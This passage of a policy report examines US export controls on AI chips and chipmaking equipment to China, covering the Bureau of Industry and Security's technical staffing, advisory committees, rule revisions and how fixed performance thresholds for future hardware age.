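The usual measure of self-sufficiency, domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market, is misleading because it can rise without any increase in domestic production. Suppose Chinese companies make the equivalent of one million H100s and China imports another two million. The domestic share is 33 percent, but if the imports stop, it becomes 100 percent. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei chairman Eric Xu's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. The claim is very likely true, but Ascend's lead reflects Nvidia's absence as much as Huawei's progress.

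A better test is whether Chinese companies can now make things that they could not otherwise have made. The timing of subsidies gives little evidence of this. The main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion. The extra 44 billion may reflect the controls, but the second round also followed American action against Huawei and Fujian Jinhua, so even the earlier trend does not show what China would have done without American pressure.

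Changes in purchasing are more revealing. Before the controls, Chinese fabs could afford domestic machines but preferred foreign ones. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Huawei's move to SMIC similarly gave SMIC a demanding customer that would otherwise have gone to TSMC. The Huawei–Xiaomi comparison thus supports both causal claims, that losing TSMC set Huawei back and that it gave SMIC business.

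Chinese companies still buy foreign equipment where they can. Hybrid bonders, which join dies by pressing tiny copper pads together, are largely free of controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026, so Chinese development continues even without controls, but the foreign supplier is still gaining sales. This suggests that Chinese makers of other tools would have had fewer customers if foreign machines had remained available.

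Investors seem to agree. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in Chinese equipment, memory and packaging companies rose sharply in late November as American restrictions tightened. The companies' existing subsidies cannot explain such a sudden rise. But investors expected higher sales, which a protected company can achieve without improving its products.

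Chinese toolmakers have tended to advance more slowly where foreign governments restricted the most, which suggests that controls are not the main cause of their technical progress. EUV machines have been unavailable to China since 2019, and Chinese versions are still years from production. Chinese firms did much better in polishing, which faced no comparable ban. The difficulty of building a machine seems to matter more than the incentive to replace it.

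The controls have probably sped up self-sufficiency where Chinese companies already had a workable product and needed customers, as in etching, deposition and 7-nanometre manufacturing. Their effect on HBM is less clear, because high prices would have drawn CXMT into the market sooner or later. In EUV lithography, the controls gave China a strong reason to build its own machine, but six years of effort have not yet produced a working chip.

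## Where governments get their technical knowledge

BIS wrote its limit on DRAM factories three times between October 2022 and January 2025, partly because the first version relied on a dimension that memory makers define for themselves. An engineer at a memory company could probably have warned BIS of this, but the engineer's employer might have been competing with the Chinese factories the limit was meant to cover. Officials who write chip controls often need facts from people with a stake in the answer, so they compare several sources.

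### Licensing staff and the departments that review their work

Export Administration, the branch of BIS that writes rules and reviews licence applications, provides most of the bureau's engineering judgement. Its licensing officers and engineers read confidential applications in which exporters describe a product, its buyer and its purpose. They can learn what Chinese companies are trying to obtain from these applications, but little about what happens inside a Chinese fab. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, also promotes American exports, and this can conflict with restricting them.

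The departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the same applications. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, they have 30 days to make a recommendation, and two interagency committees handle disagreements. Defense officials know more about military uses, and Energy officials can consult the nuclear weapons laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest computers. Neither department is responsible for promoting chip exports, so both have more reason to be cautious.

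These reviewers don't always see all the information relevant to an application. In June 2025 GAO found that BIS processes applications in an unclassified database, while the other departments use a classified one. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few outside reviewers can open, and Energy officials sometimes don't know that a report exists. Without the report, an engineer can assess a machine correctly and still miss the risk posed by its buyer. Reviewers told GAO that they had recommended denying some applications just to start the dispute process, because they would then get more information.

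### Staff, money and workload

Export Administration had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS as a whole grew from 403 to 585, but more than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, and most of the others went to enforcement. GAO's figures and those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* show how the work changed:

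| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | 142 |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |

BIS processed about 114 applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023, by which time the same branch was also writing the chip rules. GAO found that BIS had made no bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and did not document how it arrived at its yearly staffing requests.

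Many experienced people have since left BIS. Its headcount had fallen by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews. Export Administration had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers, several engineers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of the branch's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July.

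Critics link these losses to slower licensing. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wrote that the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's annual report, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the departures. The number of applications processed fell by about as much as the staff, but that drop has other possible causes. Companies reportedly filed 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, the government shut down for 43 days, and officials temporarily suspended licensing early in the year.

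The departures probably matter more for writing rules, where one experienced engineer can prevent a mistake that affects a whole industry. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, told Bloomberg that the cuts make BIS less able to revise rules and foresee their unintended effects.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, less than the $252 million penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials in February 2026 for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. For 2027 BIS requested $450 million, mostly for enforcement. Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, asked Congress in the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget* to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and to fund 38 more engineers and technical experts for $11.7 million. These engineers would make licence determinations and serve as technical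 witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request would therefore add almost ten enforcement jobs for each technical one, and even the engineers would mainly support enforcement.

### The advisory committees

BIS also gets advice from technical advisory committees of industry and government representatives. The industry members know their own products and customers in detail. They are unpaid, must be American citizens and must keep the discussions confidential, so BIS can show them a rule before it is public. The committee for chips and computers advised on technical specifications and on what foreign companies could already supply, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)*. The committee also helped BIS define TPP.

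The advisory committees also used to hold open sessions, some of which lasted hours. Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) that the sessions let staff hear from companies that had no committee seat. One former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who dialled in. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, doubted the sessions' value because senior officials rarely attended and it was unclear whether BIS acted on what it heard.

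An older version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Technical Advisory Committees* lists six committees and shows that BIS cancelled every meeting scheduled for October to December 2025. An open session that September had lasted 36 seconds, with all lines muted. By late November 2026, the page listed only two committees, one for emerging technology and one for deregulation, with no meetings scheduled. It no longer listed the committee for chips and computers, although BIS had just made a major change to its rules for foundries.

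The emerging technology committee can include chip experts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) allows up to 50 members and requires them to obtain a top-level security clearance, which lets them discuss intelligence reports with officials. But getting a clearance can take many months, and many engineers in the American chip industry can't join because they aren't US citizens. BIS budgets $27,498 a year for the committee, including about a third of one employee's time.

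### How comments corrected a rule

Anyone can comment on a published rule, but companies are especially well placed to notice when a rule does not fit the way they keep records, as happened with the October 2022 chip controls.

Besides AI chips and the computers containing them, that rule covered products "identified elsewhere" on the control list if they performed at least as well. A server with encryption, for example, might belong under entry 5A002, which covers encryption products. Such a server now needed a licence for China if it contained a powerful enough AI chip, but it had the same control-list code as an ordinary encrypted server.

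Several commenters objected that their compliance systems could not handle this. One suggested that BIS create new entries, or new paragraphs within existing ones, so that companies could program their inventory and shipping software to recognise the restricted products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, and in October 2023 it added a paragraph ending in ".z" to each of the nine entries it identified as ones that could contain such products. The restricted server became 5A002.z, and an ordinary one kept its old code. BIS also replaced the phrase about products identified elsewhere with the new codes in both the licence requirement and the foreign direct product rule.

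Some chips needed only a notification, and companies then asked whether computers containing them needed one too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in April 2024 that they did, in a rule described in its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Settling which computers the chip limits covered therefore took two revisions over eighteen months.

Another comment on the 2022 rule exposed a mistake. BIS had applied a national security control to technology for AI computers, so companies needed a licence to share it with people from any country except Canada. BIS said it had not intended this and removed the control.

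Commenters also asked BIS to consult industry before publishing a rule and to allow more time before it takes effect. BIS agreed that consultation is useful but said it had needed to act quickly in 2022, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Open consultation carries a similar risk. Huawei, for example, stockpiled memory after the plan for the 2024 rule leaked. Confidential committees are meant to avoid this problem, but BIS consulted them before issuing the October 2022 rule, and the rule still contained the mistakes.

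### Teardowns, intelligence and outside research

Exporters and officials know little about what Chinese factories produce. Teardown firms such as TechInsights buy finished products, open the chips and photograph the circuits under electron microscopes. They can measure a memory cell or identify the foundry that made a die, as TechInsights did with Huawei's Ascend 910B. But a teardown doesn't show how many dies the factory threw away, and it can't begin until a product is available. The firms sell their reports mainly to chip companies and investors, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise striking finds but also to protect their reputation for accuracy.

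Intelligence agencies can learn about a factory's plans and suppliers before it ships anything. But an analyst who intercepts a purchase order still needs an engineer to explain what the ordered machine can do. Officials also often cannot show secret information to the companies or foreign governments they want to persuade. American officials did share an intelligence report with the Dutch prime minister in 2019, but the report concerned a single machine.

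Outside researchers, such as those behind CSET's survey of the supply chain, work from public documents, trade data, satellite images and interviews. They publish their methods, so others can find their mistakes, and they can spend months on a question that a licensing officer has no time for. But they often rely on estimates, such as those for smuggled memory. Some also campaign for particular policies or depend on donors who do, and others sell research to investors.

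### Expertise and commercial interest

The people who know a manufacturing process best usually work for companies that use it or sell the machines for it. These companies often want looser rules, but some benefit from stricter ones. Micron competes with CXMT and could gain from controls on Chinese memory, and American toolmakers would like their Dutch and Japanese rivals to face the same restrictions they do. Officials can therefore learn a good deal by asking companies with opposing interests the same question.

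Governments can also ask industry for facts that officials can check. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could test the Semiconductor Industry Association's case for exempting small chips with a simple calculation, but granting the association's request not to count dummy transistors would have made BIS dependent on design files. The same organisation can give both good and bad advice, so BIS would lose information it needs if it excluded industry.

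Confidentiality rules do not remove bias. The emerging technology committee's outside members serve "in a representative capacity", meaning they speak for their industry. They are not government employees, so the law that bars officials from taking part in matters affecting their own finances does not apply to them.

A bill from Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would create new advisory committees for chips, AI and other fields. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements, serve three-year terms and report to Congress, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, published by Cramer's office. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to review its 2025 rule for foundries and report within 120 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by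 43 votes to 1. The new committees would restore a source of advice, but BIS would still need its own engineers to judge that advice.

*BIS STRENGTH Act to Expand Technical Staffing for Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Kamlager-Dove's office, announced another bipartisan bill, this one to strengthen the bureau's technical workforce. Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The maximum salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and an experienced chip designer can earn far more in industry, especially when company shares are included.

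Secondments would bring in people with current knowledge without requiring them to change jobs permanently. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to two years at a time, but not from ordinary companies. A scheme for borrowing company staff would need rules on their shareholdings, on cases involving their employer and on their return to it. But if BIS borrowed a lithography engineer and barred them from every decision affecting lithography companies, it would lose most of the benefit. Recently retired engineers would have fewer conflicts of interest, and their knowledge would still be useful for processes that have been in production for years.

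A permanent technical centre could avoid some of these problems. The government already pays independent organisations to run research centres, including Lawrence Livermore, and gives them access to confidential data on condition that they avoid conflicts of interest. A similar centre for chips could take products apart, test proposed limits against them and keep its staff when administrations change. It would be slow to build and would still depend on companies for information about unreleased processes. But it is the most promising of these remedies, because its engineers could check companies' claims and would have no product of their own to sell.

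### What specialists need to know, and how they enter government

This work combines several kinds of knowledge that people rarely learn together. A specialist on AI chips should be able to calculate TPP from a data sheet and explain why a chip with a low score might still run a language model quickly. A specialist on equipment needs to know how a manufacturing process fits together, including which steps an older machine could do with more time and lower yield. Anyone drafting the rule also has to anticipate how a company's lawyers will read it. The word "uniquely" in the SMIC listing was as much a drafting problem as a technical one. Knowledge of Chinese helps in reading company filings and purchasing notices, and statistics helps in judging production estimates.

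No single career provides all of this knowledge, and specialists have entered government by different routes. Khan studied the supply chain at CSET before he joined the National Security Council. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the White House in 2021 and later became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Fellowships offer a way in earlier in a career, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has used them to place scientists and engineers in Washington since 1973. Academics can also contribute without taking a government job. In 1995, for example, the Commerce Department paid Goodman and his colleagues to study supercomputer limits.

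Lawyers often reach senior positions. Kessler was a trade lawyer and had served elsewhere in the Commerce Department during President Trump's first term. Bloomberg reports that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications. It also reports that career staff warned him that the 2025 rule on subsidiaries of listed companies would be hard to implement, though a person familiar with the bureau disputes this.

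Borman worked at BIS for more than three decades. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) describes him as the agency's longtime expert on the regulations for products with both civilian and military uses. He left in 2025 and now practises trade law.

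## Aiming controls at the next generation of hardware

Technical specialists can help a government most before a new kind of hardware goes on general sale. Chipmakers present new transistors at research conferences and order the machines to make them years before they sell the chips. Memory makers agree on standards before they build the products. An engineer who follows this work can often tell what the next generation will need. If a control takes effect at that stage, buyers have little to stockpile and suppliers lose few existing customers.

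Past controls came at very different stages:

| Item | When its importance was clear | First restriction on supply to China | What Chinese buyers obtained in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | By 2018 | 2019 | None |
| Design software for gate-all-around transistors | By December 2021 | October 2022 | Unknown, but no Chinese fab could make the chips |
| Immersion DUV machines | By 2018, when TSMC used them for 7 nm chips | September 2023, extended to older models in 2024 | Enough to equip SMIC's 7 nm production |
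| High-bandwidth memory | By 2016, when Nvidia adopted it for data-centre chips | December 2024 | More than 10 million stacks |

ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Reuters' *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool*. But it continued to sell immersion machines there after the first Dutch restrictions. Chinese companies accounted for 70 percent of its immersion machine sales in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

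The benefits of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were clear eight years before the United States controlled its export. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's first data-centre chip with HBM had a memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the best of the previous generation.

### Gate-all-around transistors

To make a gate-all-around transistor, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches the silicon-germanium away from the sides, and fills the gaps with gate material, which then surrounds the silicon channels. Samsung began commercial production of these transistors in June 2022, and TSMC uses them in its 2-nanometre process.

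The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed in December 2021 to control design software for gate-all-around chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) put this and three other agreed controls into force ahead of the rest. The bureau used a section of the Export Control Reform Act that covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The control applies to software that is specially designed for these chips and either turns a description of a circuit into a finished layout or optimises the circuit's power use or timing.

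Engineers need chip design software long before a factory needs the machines to make the chip, because designing an advanced chip usually takes two years or more. A control on software can therefore act earlier than one on equipment. It also covers Chinese designers who plan to have their chips made by Samsung or TSMC.

BIS recognized that the software was important but had trouble defining it. Suppliers sell packages for designing chips with several kinds of transistor, and BIS conceded that the term "specially designed" could be hard to apply because the details are proprietary. It asked companies which features are particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits, and delayed the software control by 60 days so that they could comment.

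In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added controls on technology for producing gate-all-around transistors. This includes manufacturing knowledge such as "process recipes", the settings for a particular manufacturing step. The rule also tightened controls on the etching machines needed to make these transistors and on masks for EUV lithography. BIS excluded the vertical transistors in flash memory, which also have gates all around but which it never meant to cover.

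This rule requires a licence for every country except those that adopt equivalent controls. BIS also let companies continue existing work with partners in allied countries and keep existing employees from countries such as China, as long as they report on it each year. It explained that American companies struggle to hire and keep foreign experts in this field.

The effect of the software control is hard to measure because Chinese fabs lack EUV machines, and that alone may keep them from mass-producing gate-all-around chips. The control should matter sooner to a company such as Xiaomi, whose 3-nanometre phone processor still uses fins, if it wants to move to TSMC's 2-nanometre gate-all-around process.

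A much broader software restriction lasted only five weeks. Synopsys (2025), a leading supplier of chip-design software, received a letter from BIS on 29 May 2025 restricting its sales to China, and another on 2 July withdrawing the restriction. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) reports that the three companies together hold more than 70 percent of the Chinese market. The restriction affected customers who designed ordinary chips, so it did far more commercial damage than the 2022 control. The government withdrew it as trade tensions eased.

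### The case against early control

Officials who act early may restrict a technology that never becomes important. The 2022 rule also restricted know-how for pressure gain combustion, a method that could make gas turbines over 10 percent more efficient, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had not found any engine in production that used it.

Regulators can correctly predict which technology will matter and still fail to control it if they define it wrongly. The US control list had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits", which the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted in 2024 because entry 3A090 now covers AI chips. The older entry had not stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 in China. Regulators had foreseen that neural networks would need powerful chips, but not that these would be general parallel processors first built for graphics.

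Early controls can also slow research at home. The 2024 rule covers quantum computers, and BIS wrote that restricting what foreign employees could learn would be "devastating" to progress in that field. More than half of American degrees related to quantum information go to temporary residents. BIS therefore allowed companies to share the technology with foreign employees and report the sharing annually.

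Early controls may also drive customers away before they depend on a product. A Chinese chip designer that has used one company's software for years must retrain its engineers to switch, but a designer choosing tools for a new kind of transistor can start with a Chinese supplier if one exists. Early controls therefore work best where no Chinese supplier exists and a new one would take many years to develop.

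Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap that controls create will last. They cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is weaker for chipmaking, because a skilled mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, while an EUV machine depends on thousands of suppliers. It is more convincing for chip designs and software, which people can carry or copy.

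These objections are a reason to keep early controls narrow rather than to have none. An expiry date would limit the harm from a wrong guess, and a reporting requirement would let officials watch a technology before deciding whether to restrict it.

### How fixed limits age

A limit that fits today's products can soon be far from the best ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly 102 Nvidia data-centre chips improved from the mid-2000s to 2025:

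| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.0 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 years |

Epoch AI had estimated growth of only 36 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Its estimate covered chips from many manufacturers and treated specialised AI units separately from general ones, while Del Sozzo and colleagues counted whichever was faster. The two figures give a reasonable range for a projection.

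Take the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has a TPP of about 56,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. If the best chip improves at the measured rates, the gap grows as follows:

| Year | TPP at 36% a year | TPP at 62.3% a year | Memory bandwidth at 22.6% a year (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
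| 2025 | 56,000 | 56,000 | 8,000 |
| 2028 | 141,000 | 239,000 | 14,700 |
| 2030 | 261,000 | 631,000 | 22,200 |

By 2030 the best chip would reach 12 to 30 times the TPP limit, but only 3.4 times the bandwidth limit. The TPP estimate may be too low. Each chip in Nvidia's newest rack already has a TPP of at least 140,000, largely because Nvidia designed it for fast 4-bit arithmetic.

Chinese chips are improving too, and the limit will stop making sense once Chinese companies can easily make chips that reach it. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000. At the growth rates in the table, its successors would pass 21,000 in two to three years. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap includes a chip with a TPP of 32,000 due in late 2028, though SMIC's slow progress could delay it.

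Fixed limits also begin to cover products that nobody meant to restrict. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to need a notification for China, while Tesla's D1 and three Tachyum processors might need a full licence. CSET classes all of these as general-purpose processors, which BIS probably did not intend to control, since it left them out of its list of covered chip types.

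They reach the limits because designers have added units for multiplying matrices. With Intel's version, each core can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. For a 64-core processor running at 3 billion cycles per second,

TPP = 2,048 × 64 × 3 billion / 1 trillion × 8 = 3,146

which is above the 2,400 at which a data-centre chip may need a notification. A 128-core processor at the same speed would score 6,291, enough for a full licence, and Intel has sold 128-core Xeons since 2024. Without the matrix units, the 64-core processor would do 256 operations per core per cycle and score only 393.

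CSET expects American companies to disable these units in versions for China. It warns that buyers may still turn to Chinese processors for fear of wider restrictions, and notes that China provided 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. But exempting all general-purpose processors would let Chinese companies run AI models on them and keep their scarce AI chips for training.

### Keeping a limit up to date

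When BIS announced the H200 rule, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The rule itself contains two fixed numbers and no date for reviewing them. Officials have several other ways to set a limit:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | TPP of 4,800 in 3A090 | Officials must notice when it is out of date and agree on a new one |
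| Scheduled increases | Transistor count for foundries | The schedule may not match actual progress |
| Share of the best American chip's performance | Half the speed of the leading chip | Every American advance loosens the control |
| Small margin above the best Chinese chip | House Select Committee's proposal | Officials must know what Chinese factories can make |
| Named products | The 1984 list of supercomputers | Each new product requires a decision |

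Raising limits on a fixed schedule gives companies the most certainty. The transistor threshold that foundries use for packages without HBM rises from 30 billion to 40 billion by 2029, or about 10 percent a year. That may suit phone processors, but a schedule based on AI chips would have loosened the controls quickly. If the 2022 TPP limit of 4,800 had doubled every 1.43 years, by spring 2025 it would have passed the H100's TPP of 15,824, which is still twice that of Huawei's newest chip.

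In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed tying the limit to Chinese production instead. American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best one China makes in commercial quantities. BIS would reset the limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth each year after an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Moolenaar argued that this would keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware without giving them much more computing power than they could get at home.

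It is hard to decide which chips count as ones China can make. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, higher than the 950's, but many of its dies came from TSMC and most of its memory is foreign. With a margin of 10 percent, the limit would be about 13,800 if the 910C counted and 8,800 if only the 950 did. Huawei would also have a reason to hide its progress if it wanted to keep American competitors out, while Chinese AI developers would benefit if officials overestimated that progress.

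Moolenaar's proposal would also cap China's total computing power, including chips made in China, at 10 percent of America's. China has about 14 percent as much computing power as the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures for chips installed since 2022. The cap might therefore block all sales at first, even of chips that met the performance limits. It would at least address the problem of buyers making up for weaker chips by buying more.

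Listing products by name leaves the least doubt about which chips a control covers. BIS achieved similar clarity in January 2026 by limiting its new policy to chips already on sale in the United States. But someone has to assess every later product, including slightly altered versions of old ones. Lists are practical for lithography machines because ASML introduces few models, but they are less practical for chips.

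A fixed threshold with a mandatory annual review would probably work best for AI chips. Officials could compare the threshold with Chinese production and with ordinary processors, then raise it, lower it or add an exemption. The reviews would need more technical staff than BIS has now, but so would an automatic formula, because someone would have to check whether it still measures the right thing.

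### High-numerical-aperture EUV

ASML's newest lithography machines use the same light as earlier EUV machines but focus it from a wider angle. Their numerical aperture is 0.55 instead of 0.33. The resolution formula gives

0.28 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 7 nanometres

for the smallest half-pitch, compared with 11 for the earlier machines. A fab can therefore print some layers in one exposure that would otherwise need two or more. The drawback for AI chips is that each exposure covers only 429 square millimetres, half the usual area. A fab that wanted to make a die the size of the H100 would have to join two exposures precisely.

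ASML is the only supplier of the new EUV machines, and their optics come from the German company Zeiss. Controls on EUV machines already cover them, and the 2024 rule covers EUV masks. Extending the ban to the new machines therefore costs ASML no current sales in China, and their high price, about $400 million each, makes them easy to track. Officials still have to control parts and expertise. Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick had raised concerns with ASML that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this to Reuters and said it had never shipped specially designed EUV components there either.

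### Bonding machines

Most chip packages still connect dies with solder bumps. Hybrid bonding instead joins two insulating surfaces that have small copper pads set into them. A manufacturer polishes the surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together. The insulators stick to each other, and gentle heating makes the copper pads expand and join.

The pads used in hybrid bonding can be much closer together than bumps. At a spacing of 40 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 625 connections, and at 10 micrometres it holds 10,000. A designer can then split a processor into several dies and lose less speed between them. This would help a company such as Huawei, which has to use small dies because SMIC's yields are low. Memory makers also want hybrid bonding for taller HBM stacks, because it removes the gaps that bumps leave between dies.

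The Netherlands could restrict exports of hybrid bonders made by Besi, the leading supplier, since these machines are still largely uncontrolled. China accounted for 45 percent of Besi's sales in late 2025, but that figure includes older packaging machines, so a control on hybrid bonders alone would put a smaller share of sales at risk. American and Dutch officials would still need the governments of Austria, Singapore and South Korea to join them, because companies in those countries also make bonding equipment.

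China is already competent at bonding whole wafers together, which YMTC does to make flash memory and other companies do to make camera sensors. A broad control on bonding machines would therefore hit ordinary products and create customers for Naura's new bonder. Officials could instead restrict only machines that place individual dies, using limits on accuracy and speed, as BIS did for the machines that etch HBM. Besi's leading machines place a die to within about 100 nanometres.

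Hybrid bonders are the best candidate here for a new equipment control, but the time for an effective one is running out. If the MATCH Act passes, officials could examine these machines during its review of chokepoint equipment. They would need to find out how well Naura's machine performs in production, because a ban would achieve little if Chinese packaging companies could soon replace Besi's machines with it.

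### The next generations of HBM

BIS set the limit on memory bandwidth density more than a year before HBM4 went on sale, so the control was in place early. HBM4 has more than five times the permitted density, and later generations will presumably exceed the limit by even more, so BIS does not need to revise the definition to cover them.

The control costs SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron little while HBM is scarce, because they can sell their output elsewhere. They would lose more if demand fell, or if CXMT caught up and took Chinese customers they might otherwise have kept. Controls on equipment for stacking and bonding could delay CXMT, but a stricter limit on finished memory would not.

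HBM4 also makes the base die more important. SK Hynix has TSMC make this die in a 12-nanometre process, which allows faster circuits than a memory factory could produce. If CXMT wanted TSMC to do the same, the foundry rule would require a licence, because the process is below the threshold of 16 or 14 nanometres. But CXMT could turn to SMIC, which has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019.

Flash memory may create a gap in the rules. Several companies are developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies much like HBM stacks its dies. In their work on inference hardware, Ma and Patterson expect high-bandwidth flash to offer ten times the capacity of HBM at similar speed. Frequent writes wear flash out, so it suits a model's fixed weights better than caches that change with every token.

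BIS defined HBM with DRAM in mind, and its January 2026 bandwidth limit counts only DRAM, so high-bandwidth flash might escape both. BIS could extend the controls to stacked flash above the density threshold it uses for HBM. Sellers would lose almost no current sales because the product is not yet widely used. The longer-term risk is that YMTC, which has experience in both flash and bonding, may be able to supply stacked flash itself.

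### Optical links

Chips in the same rack usually exchange data over copper. At the speeds of the newest links, a copper cable works over only a metre or two. For longer distances, a transceiver turns the electrical signal into light and sends it through glass fibre. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. Operators can then connect more chips at high speed, so a buyer with slower chips can use large numbers of them more effectively.

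Nvidia and Broadcom sell switches with co-packaged optics, and TSMC has developed a manufacturing process for them. But Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of optical transceivers and supply American data centres. The United States and its allies therefore don't control the supply of optical links, as a chokepoint would require. A ban on components would do little to Huawei, which already relies on optical links in its large systems, and China could retaliate by withholding transceivers.

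Officials could instead limit the speed of the links on exported AI chips, whether copper or optical. The published limits in 3A090 have not included link speed since 2023, but the private letters of April 2025 reportedly set a limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second. For H200 exports, BIS requires companies to state the link speed and have a laboratory confirm it, but sets no maximum. BIS's definition of link speed leaves out connections to other chips in the same package, and this omission will matter more as designers put more dies in each package.

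A new limit on link speed would cost Nvidia sales only of chips that met the other limits. It would also do less than the 2022 link test might have done, because Huawei says its own Ascend 950 has a link speed of 2,000 gigabytes per second. The limit would make imported chips less useful for training but would not stop a Chinese company from building a large cluster.

### Inference chips without HBM

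Some inference chips keep a model's weights in SRAM on the processor die, with the model split across many chips. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU works this way and uses no HBM, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Nvidia acquired the design in a deal worth $20 billion.

Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, twenty times the H20's memory bandwidth. But it would take at least 305 of these chips, or about five wafers' worth of large dies, to hold a 70-gigabyte model that fits on a single H20. Nvidia therefore combines these chips with its ordinary processors and uses each for part of the work.

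In March 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* cited a source who said the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for China. Jensen Huang called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). Nvidia later denied another report of sales to China, saying it had "no China-specific LPU product" planned (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*). That statement does not rule out selling the standard product there.

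The present rules do cover Groq's first chip, because it can do 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 6,000. A designer could remove most of this arithmetic, however, and still produce text quickly for one user. At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte and needs two operations, so a chip that reads 80 trillion bytes per second needs

80 × 2 × 8 = 1,280 TPP

to keep up with its memory. That is below every limit in 3A090. The January 2026 bandwidth limit would not help, because BIS defines it as traffic to DRAM, and a chip with only SRAM has none. The private letters of 2025 refer to "memory bandwidth", but it is unclear whether that includes memory on the die.

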